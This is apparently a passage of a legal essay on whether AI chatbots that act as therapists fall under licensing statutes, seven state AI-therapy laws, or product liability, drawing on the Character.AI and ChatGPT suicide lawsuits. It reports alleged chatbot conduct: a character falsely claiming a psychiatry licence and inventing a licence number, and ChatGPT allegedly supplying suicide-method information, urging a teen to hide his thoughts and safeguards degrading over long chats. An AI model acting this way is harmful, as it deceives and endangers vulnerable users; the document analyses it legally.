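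California law is more precise about what a disclaimer can do. It exempts many unlicensed practitioners of alternative medicine from the ban in section 2052 if they tell each client in writing that they have no licence, describe their training and get a signed acknowledgement. Even then, they may not advise anyone to stop a prescribed drug, or wilfully treat someone in a way that risks serious harm. Tech Justice Law argues that OpenAI cannot use the exemption because it never disclosed that ChatGPT was unlicensed, although the same passage is badly drafted and reads as if the company had met two of the other conditions. If the Wan family's allegations are true, disclosure would not have protected OpenAI under these rules, because a schedule that reduces a prescribed drug to zero is advice to stop taking it.

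A general warning at the bottom of the screen falls far short of what this exemption requires, and it seems unlikely to outweigh months of conversation in which the chatbot behaves like a therapist. Still, a prominent and repeated notice should carry some weight when the user is an adult who is thinking clearly. It will carry the least weight when the user is in a manic or psychotic episode, and those cases are the most likely to reach court.

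### Comparing a company with a person

A therapist decides what to say to the patient in front of her, whereas OpenAI's staff make their decisions about ChatGPT months earlier, when they train and test a model that will then talk to hundreds of millions of people. Negligence depends on conduct, and one terrible reply does not prove that the staff were careless. Comparing the reply with a competent therapist's means judging the company by something that no employee did.

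Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the section does not settle what standard of care applies.

Supporters of the functional argument have a better answer in employment law. A hospital that employs a thousand therapists is liable for the negligence of each one, even if it hired and supervised them all with great care. Courts adopted this rule partly because the employer profits from the work and can spread the cost. Judging a chatbot's replies as if an employee had written them would likewise make its maker liable for every harmful reply that a competent therapist would not have given, however well the maker had tested the model. A company might reasonably ask why it should bear such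 a heavy liability for a free conversation that the user started.

### Licensing statutes and careful conduct

Negligence per se works best with a statute that requires a specific precaution, such as stopping at a red light. Section 2052 requires a certificate but gives no guidance on how to talk to a man with nerve pain or suicidal thoughts. The majority in *Brown v. Shyne* refused to connect the missing licence with the injury for this reason, and OpenAI can make the same argument. The same words would have done Lines the same harm if a licensed doctor had typed them.

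The dissenting judge's reasoning applies well to chatbots. He argued that patients cannot test a healer's competence themselves, so the state tests it for them, and an untested healer who injures someone causes the very harm the law was meant to prevent. In 1926 the majority could reply that the jury had heard about the chiropractor's training and method and could judge his skill directly. A jury would find that much harder with a language model, whose makers cannot fully explain why it gave a particular answer. New York's legislature later took the dissenter's side on unlicensed medical practice, and Lines can use California's presumption if he meets its four conditions.

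Even so, OpenAI could try to rebut the presumption by proving that it took due care, and the jury would then need to know whose care to compare OpenAI's with. Lines's lawyers want the law of medicine to apply to their fifth claim, but in their failure-to-warn claim they measure OpenAI against a "reasonably prudent technology company".

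## The case for reserving therapy to licensed people

Many legislators and professional associations share the unease of the dissenting judge in *Brown v. Shyne* about judging an outsider as if he belonged to the profession. They think ChatGPT should not have been treating a suicidal man at all, so they do not want a jury to ask whether it treated him as well as a competent psychologist would have. Steve Padilla, a California state senator who wrote a bill on the subject, said AI could be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself", according to his office.

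The argument depends on what a state can demand of a therapist. She must keep what her patients tell her confidential, and a licensing board can end her career. She can also phone a patient who misses a session or find him a hospital bed. If something goes wrong, she is the person who has to explain why she didn't call. A chatbot has no career to lose, and the engineers who trained it would not have known about the patient.

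Sponsors of the state bills tend to stress one part of this case or another. Lori Urso, a Rhode Island senator, said that the operation of AI systems is "often inconsistent with professional standards", according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026). An opinion piece in the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, put more emphasis on the human relationship, arguing that chatbots lack the perspective and nuance a person brings to therapy and that licensing exists to keep unqualified people out of such work.

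Therapists also benefit when the law keeps competitors out, an old complaint about licensing in every trade. Kyle Hillman of the National Association of Social Workers' Illinois chapter welcomed that state's law as a win for "both public protection and professional integrity", Southern Illinois Now reported. *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that such a ban could deny people a safe and effective treatment. That would be a serious harm if chatbots proved to be both. The argument from accountability would still hold, but it would matter much less to someone who can't find or afford a therapist.

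A harder objection is that states already license hospitals and pharmacies, so an accountable licence holder need not be human. Supporters can reply that those licences work because the institution must employ licensed people, as a pharmacy must employ a pharmacist. The closest equivalent would be a company that ran a therapy chatbot under a psychologist's supervision, and states disagree about whether to allow that.

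### Seven state laws

Published counts of the states that restrict AI therapy differ. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists seven, using information from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group: Illinois and Nevada from 2025, then Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) named the same seven in November. Neither list includes Nebraska, although both include Tennessee, which has much the same rule. Nebraska's LB 525 forbids a chatbot service to present itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*.

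This comparison covers only the seven states that wrote provisions specifically about AI in mental health care. The best reason to leave out Nebraska is that its rule is part of a general law on chatbots, just as California's section 4999.9 is part of a wider rule on health care titles. Utah belongs in a different group because it allows mental health chatbots under certain conditions.

Some of the seven forbid only claiming to be a therapist and do not restrict who may provide therapy, so "ban" is too strong a word for them.

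| State and start date | What a company may not do | May a clinician let AI talk with clients as part of therapy? | Sanctions in the law | Can an injured person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, July 2025 | Claim that AI provides professional care, or offer AI "specifically programmed" to provide it | No | Up to $15,000 per violation; discipline for clinicians | No such right in the text |
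| Illinois, August 2025 | Provide or offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | No | Up to $10,000 per violation | No such right in the text |
| Vermont, June 2026 | Provide or offer mental health services without a professional | Yes, if the clinician reviews and approves the services | Consumer protection law; discipline for clinicians | Yes |
| Rhode Island, June 2026 | Provide or offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Yes, within an established relationship and with consent | None stated, except for breaches of confidentiality | No such right in the text |
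| Tennessee, July 2026 | Claim that AI is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | The law sets no rule | Civil liability | Yes |
| Maine, July 2026 | Offer therapy unless a licensed professional provides it | No | Unfair trade practices law; discipline for clinicians | Possibly, for financial loss |
| Colorado, August 2026 | Claim or imply that AI provides psychotherapy or its equivalent | Only while the clinician takes part in real time | Consumer protection law; discipline for clinicians | Doubtful |

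Illinois has the broadest ban. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* covers any service provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, apart from religious counselling and peer support. Rhode Island's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) copies much of the wording but leaves out "improve", so a chatbot that helps a lonely but healthy person feel better could count as providing therapy in Illinois but not in Rhode Island.

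The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines mental health services as diagnosing, treating or addressing someone's condition through both therapeutic communication and therapeutic decisions, which are final clinical choices about diagnosis or care. A company could argue that its chatbot only talks and makes no such decisions, although a chatbot that picks a treatment exercise each week is arguably choosing the treatment. The definition is narrow for a statute whose stated purpose includes preventing suicide.

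The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans AI systems "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. It also bars a provider from claiming, or knowingly causing its AI to claim, that the system is a therapist. The word "knowingly" gives a company some protection when its chatbot falsely claims a qualification that nobody programmed into it, at least until someone reports the problem.

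As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026) would have barred any person or company from offering psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it. The version the governor signed in June, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), omits that clause. Companies outside the profession now face limits only on the words they use, including any suggestion that a chatbot keeps secrets as a therapist must. Wellness tools, even ones for safety planning, are exempt if they don't diagnose or treat disorders and plainly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care.

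Gretchen Rydin, one of the bill's sponsors, described it as requiring a licensed human to administer all psychotherapy, according to DHInsights. Her description is accurate for therapy by licensed professionals, but whether it holds for everyone else depends on Colorado's older licensing law, which legislators did not write with chatbots in mind.

Tennessee's law is the shortest. According to Healthcare Law Insights, it bars developers and deployers from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional but does not regulate the conversations themselves.

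### What clinicians may hand over

Suppose a psychologist wants a patient with panic attacks to practise with a chatbot between weekly sessions. The chatbot would ask the patient about his week, suggest exercises and send the psychologist a summary.

In Illinois, a licensed therapist can use AI to schedule appointments, handle billing, prepare notes and find referrals, but not to communicate therapeutically with a patient or detect the patient's emotions. Using AI on a recording or transcript of a session requires the patient's written consent, and ticking a box to accept general terms of use does not count. The Illinois General Assembly also left physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional. It probably meant to exempt psychiatrists from these limits, but the omission, read literally, would stop them from offering psychotherapy.

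Maine bars clinicians from letting AI interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication, except in approved research or a use that federal health agencies have authorised, according to Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI legislation. Nevada lets clinicians use AI only for administrative support, such as organising session notes, and they must check the result. *AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide from the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, says members may still use AI to assist them with therapy and assessment, which looks more permissive than the statute.

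Colorado would let the therapist use the chatbot for treatment only while she was taking part in the conversation, so the patient could not use it to practice alone between sessions. If the program offered only general exercises as therapeutic homework and carried the required notice, it could qualify as a wellness tool, and she could recommend it. Vermont would allow the chatbot if it met federal health privacy rules and she reviewed and approved the services it provided. Rhode Island would allow it if the patient consented, because she had already agreed to treat him.

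Rhode Island's arrangement leaves a gap in accountability. The psychologist is responsible for her clinical judgement and for reasonable oversight, but under the statute she is not responsible for the system's design and outputs, which the vendor controls. That is fair to her, since she can't inspect the model. However, the vendor holds no licence, so no licensed person is accountable for outputs that may cause harm, even though the arrangement is justified by having a licensed person who is accountable.

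Vermont and Rhode Island also allow tools that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. Vermont still requires a professional to prescribe or recommend them, whereas Rhode Island exempts them from its act entirely. Legislators in both states evidently accept that testing a product can sometimes substitute for licensing a person.

### Penalties and private suits

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine a violator only after a hearing, and must consider how much harm the violation caused. The limit is $10,000 per violation, so if the department counted every conversation as a violation, a thousand conversations could bring fines of up to $10 million.

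None of that money would go to an injured user. To recover damages in Illinois, she would need an ordinary claim such as negligence. She could cite the act, because Illinois courts treat the breach of a safety statute as prima facie evidence of negligence. But she would also have to show that the lack of a licensed therapist caused her injury, and the argument from the missing licence failed on that point in *Brown v. Shyne*.

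Vermont's law is more favorable to plaintiffs. It makes a company's violation a breach of the state's Consumer Protection Act, gives private parties their usual rights under that act, and preserves all their other remedies. Maine also uses consumer law, but its private remedy is for people who buy or lease something and lose money or property as a result, which may not help the family of someone who used a free chatbot. Colorado placed its new rule among AI provisions that legislators had earlier left to the attorney general to enforce, so a private suit there looks doubtful. Tennessee expressly lets injured people sue, but only over how a company presented its system.

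Rhode Island's therapy act states no fine for breaking its AI rules, but Orrick expects injunctions or the loss of a licence to be available instead. The threat of losing a licence would worry a clinician but not a software company, which doesn't have one. The act took effect on 22 June 2026, although Becker's Behavioral Health gives 1 January 2027, which Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) lists as the start date of a separate law on companion chatbots.

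### California's veto

California came close to joining the states that reserve therapy to licensed people. Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026. As his office described it, the bill would have barred companies from offering or advertising in California therapy provided by a companion chatbot, while letting licensed professionals use AI as a tool. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 on 30 August and the Senate 40 to 0 the next day.

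Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Both majorities were far larger than the two thirds needed to override him, but the session ended in November without an override. California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than four decades. For now, the state's AI-specific rule on therapy, section 4999.9, is about titles, so anyone arguing that a chatbot performed therapy unlawfully must rely on the general ban on unlicensed psychology, as the Raines have done.

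### Complaints, investigations and Pennsylvania's lawsuit

Officials do not need a new statute to act against a chatbot that claims to be a therapist. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and allied groups accused Character.AI and Meta of enabling the unlicensed practice of medicine through "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. They sent their complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and to attorneys general and licensing boards in all 50 states. Two months later Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into the same two services. He treated the matter mainly as deceptive marketing, a consumer protection question that doesn't require deciding what counts as therapy.

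On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, in state court on licensing grounds. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes an investigator who opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had already interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

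The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When asked whether it could judge if medication would help, it said that it could, as a doctor. It also claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave a false licence number.

The state relies on its Medical Practice Act, which predates the chatbot by decades and lets the board seek an injunction without showing that anyone was hurt. National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) reports that the board wants a court to stop the company from practicing medicine unlawfully. The board is not asking for damages on behalf of users.

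Character.AI's defence is that its characters are fictional. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, a spokesperson said that users create the characters for entertainment and roleplay, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer that the character isn't a real person and shouldn't be relied on for professional advice. This defence has some merit. An actor who plays a doctor does not practise medicine, even if he recites a licence number on stage, and people who pick a character from a menu usually know that it is a character.

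But an actor doesn't ask a member of the audience about his symptoms and offer him an assessment. The investigator also stepped outside the story when he asked whether the character held a licence in his own state, and the reply was plainly false. It also matters that the company's model generated the licence number, even though a user may have written Emilie's one-line description. A court that found the fiction obvious could still decide for Character.AI, since the petition describes no patient who was deceived. The character's 45,500 interactions don't settle the point, because they could be mostly play.

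*No AI Law, No Problem*, an analysis by the law firm Duane Morris, stressed after the filing that no court had tested the allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them since. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, expected the case to raise novel questions whose answers could set precedents, including whether a company practises medicine when its software pretends to and whether the user who created the character shares responsibility.

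The practice extends beyond one company. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026), an article from the news organisation Spotlight PA, reports that chatbots on five websites claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licences when prompted. The reporters were looking for such claims, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter them. It does suggest that a board suing one company at a time will have many cases to bring.

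An injunction against Character.AI might also have less effect than it seems. If Emilie became "a kind friend who knows a lot about depression", the false claim to a licence would disappear, but the conversation could continue much as before.

### Chatbots that never offer therapy

The new statutes have the same problem. Most people who confide in AI use general-purpose chatbots, which their makers do not advertise as therapy. Colorado and Tennessee regulate claims, so a company that makes none faces little legal risk there. Nevada's ban on specially programmed systems seems to exclude general-purpose chatbots. Even in Illinois, OpenAI could argue that a general assistant is not a service "provided to" improve anyone's mental health.

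If that reading is right, the laws most restrict companies that set out to build a therapy chatbot, perhaps with psychologists on staff and a procedure for emergencies. A user in Illinois who can no longer get such a product can still open ChatGPT. He may be worse protected than before, depending on how good the specialised product was.

Supporters can reply that the broader statutes also cover conduct. Illinois forbids companies to "provide" therapy as well as to advertise it, so a chatbot that assesses someone's depression and guides them through treatment could break the law whatever its maker calls it. Amy Kuhn, the sponsor of Maine's law, wanted it to ensure that chatbots "such as ChatGPT" could not replace live therapists, according to Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*. A court can consider a sponsor's purpose when interpreting an unclear statute,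 but can't use it to add words to the text.

Reading "provide" this broadly makes the law much harder to obey. A company would have to stop its chatbot from treating depression without stopping it from comforting a depressed person. The exemptions for peer support and self-help materials offer little guidance, because Illinois defines peer support as help from people who have been through similar troubles, and a chatbot that responds to its user is not obviously "material". A cautious company might have its chatbot end any conversation about distress, even with a man who had just admitted that he wanted to die. Regulators could avoid that result by enforcing the law only against sustained treatment, but the statutes don't require them to. The law is also open to a free-speech challenge, because it restricts what software may say to an adult who wants to hear it.

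Supporters reply that even a ban that misses ChatGPT stops a clinic, school or insurer from replacing its therapists with software and calling the result therapy. Nevada, for example, forbids public schools to use AI for the mental health duties of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. Preventing this kind of replacement is probably the strongest practical argument for reserving therapy to licensed people, because a patient whose insurer offers a chatbot instead of a therapist may have no other choice, unlike someone who chooses to open ChatGPT.

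### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked his advisers to draft legislation to override such laws. It listed subjects that the legislation should leave to the states, including child safety, but did not list mental health care.

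An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that a therapy law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general law overriding such statutes. States have been responsible for regulating health professions since the nineteenth century, so these statutes are harder to challenge than state rules on how companies train their models.

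Congress could still override these state laws, and which ones survived might depend on their wording. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI the same as comparable systems without it. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act would have had a good claim to that exemption. So would the main ban in Illinois, which forbids anyone to offer therapy, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Nevada's rules for "artificial intelligence providers" apply only to AI, so they would have been much more likely to be overridden.

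## The case for treating a chatbot as a product

A moratorium that exempted generally applicable laws would probably have left product liability alone, since product liability covers lawnmowers and medicines as well as software. Some lawyers think it suits chatbots better than any rule written for therapists. They think a court should examine whether OpenAI designed and tested a safe product, and need not decide whether ChatGPT behaved like a clinician.

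The argument starts from the design decisions the company's staff made. They never met the man who told a chatbot that his children might be better off without him, but they decided how much of his conversations it would remember, how warmly it would reply and what it would do when he mentioned suicide. A court can judge those decisions directly, without pretending that an employee typed the replies.

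This approach also avoids two problems with the therapist's standard. A manufacturer is responsible for foreseeable uses of its product as well as intended ones, so OpenAI gains little by never advertising ChatGPT as therapy. A judge can also find a chatbot defective without recognizing it as a kind of therapist.

### Design defects, warnings and careful companies

In 1963 the California Supreme Court held the maker of a power tool liable to William Greenman, who was using it when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. He had to prove only that the tool was defective and had injured him, not that the company had been careless. Courts call this strict liability, and most American states adopted some version of it.

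A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous. California lets a plaintiff prove one in either of two ways.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors apply their own experience, so the California Supreme Court limited the test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to dangers that ordinary users can judge. Ordinary users know that a car should not explode at a traffic light, but few know how its wheel should behave in a particular collision.

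Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Many other states leave the burden with the plaintiff and expect her to identify a reasonable alternative design.

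A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew of or could have discovered from the science of the time. The plaintiff has to show that a proper warning would have made a difference. This is hard to show if the user was in no state to heed a warning, so lawyers for children's families often argue that the company should have warned the parents.

Plaintiffs usually add a negligence claim, which does require proof of carelessness. The standard is the conduct of a "reasonably prudent technology company," in the words of Michael Lines's complaint. Under the *T.J. Hooper* rule, a company can be negligent even if it follows industry custom, so a jury could find every chatbot company negligent if they all handled suicidal users badly.

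### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants had moved to dismiss the case before any evidence came in, so Judge Anne Conway had to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on a conversational model at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI the following year. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and up. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones* and came to believe he was in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family, left the basketball team and did worse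 at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The company argued that Character.AI was a service and therefore not subject to strict liability. Florida's law on defective products did not define "product" and gave only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Judge Conway accepted that courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, as they had in suits over the video game *Mortal Kombat* and the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by a man who alleged that the app had distracted the Lyft driver who hit him. The alleged flaw was in the app itself, not in any idea it conveyed.

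Conway made the same distinction in May 2025, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned design flaws, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and characters that stuttered and said "Uhm" like people. Conway let the claims for strict liability, negligence and failure to warn go ahead. She also kept Google in the case as the alleged maker of a component, and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

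A therapist's standard of care would have fit these facts poorly. Setzer used a character described as a licensed therapist, but Conway noted that his mother never alleged that he believed it was licensed, and most of his conversations were with a fictional queen. An expert would have had trouble saying how a competent psychologist should play that role, but could easily have said that a 14-year-old should not spend months in a romance with a chatbot character.

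The ruling has less authority than its fame suggests, because no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning and no jury decided whether the design was defective. She refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 on largely undisclosed terms, according to a lawyer's slides, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026). *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the decision would bring more suits but acknowledged that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope.

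### Adam Raine and the San Francisco cases

The Raines' case relies on the same theory. Their son Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided in it about his anxiety, then about suicide. *Raine v. OpenAI*, the complaint filed by his parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as the one confidant who understood him, gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. Adam died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

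The most useful allegations for a product claim concern OpenAI's decisions. In its early years, ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, the lawyers say, OpenAI replaced that refusal with an instruction to make users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing stopped the conversations or alerted his parents.

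The lawyers argue that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, fails both of California's tests for a defective design. They say that an ordinary consumer would not expect a homework aid to become a child's confidant and then help him plan his death, and that the danger of keeping him talking far outweighed any benefit. They also argue that a safer design was clearly feasible, because OpenAI already cut off requests for copyrighted material.

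Edelson PC's complaint has weaknesses that OpenAI could exploit. In one passage, the firm dates the end of the refusal rule to May 2024, before Adam became a regular user, and in another to February 2025, five months after he became one. The difference matters to causation, because a change made in February can't have caused conversations from the previous autumn. The copyright comparison is also weaker than it looks. Refusing to reproduce a song lyric hurts nobody, whereas ending a conversation with a suicidal boy might, and OpenAI can argue that its 2024 instruction was meant to avoid abandoning him.

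On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties, as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. According to the motion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the first eight suits include claims of negligence per se, and five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs in the other three survived.

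In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits that they expected to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). By December the proceeding reportedly included 33 cases. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in their own courts that week in October, though mainly over what the company had told the public about safety.

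None of this has yet produced a decision on whether ChatGPT is a product. Murphy's order paused all challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. The San Francisco court does not appear to have ruled on the pleadings or set a trial date since then.

Another court may rule on the question first. In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to pause a suit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That suit also includes a strict liability claim, but the judge decided only that it need not wait for the state cases. In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a product liability suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and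 had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### A safeguard that weakens in long conversations

The Raines' lawyers say OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can "degrade" over a long conversation. A language model bases each reply on everything said so far, and after hundreds of messages the tone of the conversation can outweigh what the model learned in safety training. OpenAI made the admission after Adam's death, so it does not show on its own what the company knew while he was alive. The flaw is a good test of product law because no single reply reveals it.

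Suppose the man in the invented case talks to a chatbot for three hours on the night he dies, and his family sues. When he first mentions suicide, the chatbot asks whether he is safe and gives him a crisis line number. Two hundred messages later he mentions it again, and the chatbot sympathises and goes back to discussing his divorce.

| | Design defect | Professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| What the family must establish first | The chatbot is a product | The company undertook a therapist's work |
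| What counts as the wrong | A design that is unreasonably dangerous, however careful the company was | A reply that falls below what competent therapists would give |
| Main expert | An engineer who has tested the chatbot | A psychologist who has read the transcript |
| Main evidence | Test results, internal documents and alternative designs | The conversation |
| What the family must prove about the death | The design was a substantial factor in it | Competent care would probably have prevented it |
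| Best defence on liability | Any safer design would cost users more than it saved | The company never offered care |

To support the design claim, the family's engineer might run a thousand simulated conversations. Suppose she finds that the chatbot responds properly to suicidal messages 95% of the time at the start of a conversation, but only 60% of the time after 200 messages. She then tests an alternative design in which a separate program checks each new message on its own, so the conversation's length doesn't affect it. This keeps the rate at 95%, but also shows the crisis line to 0.2% of people who don't need it.

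The jury can weigh these figures at the company's scale. Suppose that people have ten million long conversations with the chatbot each week and that 0.15% of those, or 15,000, involve suicidal planning. The existing design mishandles 6,000 of them and the alternative mishandles 750. The alternative also shows a crisis line to about 20,000 other people who did not need it, or roughly four for each additional person in danger who gets a proper response. If an unnecessary warning takes a few seconds to read, most juries would think the safer design is worth it.

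The calculation changes if the alternative design ends the conversation, as the Raines want ChatGPT to do when users ask about methods. The program would then cut off 20,000 people by mistake, along with more than 14,000 who are in danger. Whether ending the conversation helps the people in danger is a clinical question, so the family would still need a psychologist. Under product law, she would testify about which design would keep more people safe rather than how a therapist would have replied.

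The family could try to avoid the risk-utility test by using the consumer-expectation test, arguing that jurors don't need an engineer to tell them that a safety feature should still work after three hours. OpenAI would probably answer that few people know what to expect from a language model in a long conversation, so *Soule* requires the risk-utility test.

Under the professional standard, the thousand simulations would not matter. The psychologist would testify that a competent therapist does not return to discussing the divorce after a patient mentions suicide a second time. Her testimony is far cheaper to produce, and the company can't rebut it by citing the chatbot's average performance. But the family can rely on it only if the court accepts that the company took on a therapist's duties.

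Causation is hard to prove either way. The man had already seen the crisis line's number that evening and had not called it. The defence will ask why showing it again would have helped, and the engineer cannot answer that. A psychiatrist would have to testify that suicidal crises often pass, and that interrupting him at that moment would probably have mattered.

The two approaches can also reach opposite results on the same conversation. A chatbot that gives one terrible answer in fifty million conversations may well be a reasonably safe product, even though any psychologist would condemn that answer. A companion chatbot could say only what a kind friend would say and still be defectively designed, because it keeps a lonely 14-year-old awake until four every morning.

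### Whether a chatbot is a product at all

OpenAI's filings in San Francisco describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This is a serious argument against treating it as a product, because people connect to the company's computers, and the company keeps changing what they connect to. In 1985 the California Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability to a pharmacy that had sold a dangerous drug, because it considered the pharmacist to be mainly providing a professional service.

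That decision is a problem for plaintiffs who also accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine, because the more a chatbot resembles a doctor, the more its work looks like a service than a product. They can make both claims in one lawsuit, but a jury may not find both convincing.

The best reply draws on the reasons for strict liability. Buyers can't inspect a product for hidden dangers, while the manufacturer can reduce those dangers and spread the cost of any that remain. Both reasons apply to ChatGPT, which one company builds and supplies to more than a billion people. Strict liability also doesn't always depend on the user owning the product. Florida, for example, applies it to companies that lease goods. According to Rinkerman, the family of a man killed at Florida State University says OpenAI itself has called ChatGPT a product.

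California courts may leave the question of whether an app is a product for trial rather than decide it early. In *Argast v. Uber Technologies* (2023), a San Diego judge tentatively ruled that the plaintiffs' allegation that the Uber app was a product was enough for them to proceed and try to prove it later. Trial court rulings don't bind other judges, as the judge noted when declining to consider other trial court rulings that Uber had cited.

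A harder objection is that a chatbot harms people through words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, partly because the fear of strict liability could keep authors from sharing ideas. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the text. If a life-threatening error in a reference book is not a product defect, a chatbot's sympathetic reply seems even less like one.

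But the same court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be similar. A chatbot is in some ways closer to the chart, because no author chose to express its reply and the user can't compare that reply with other readers' copies. In other ways it is closer to the book, because people talk to it about God, love and politics as well as using it for practical tasks.

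Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas works well for features such as age checks and session limits, which have nothing to do with ideas. It works less well for a model's warmth or its habit of agreeing, because those features consist of words. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but a lawyer could say something similar about a book's typeface and binding. Judges who follow her will have to decide how much of a chatbot's manner counts as design. Plaintiffs also have reason to stress design because a federal law, Section 230, protects online services from many claims over content that other people supply.

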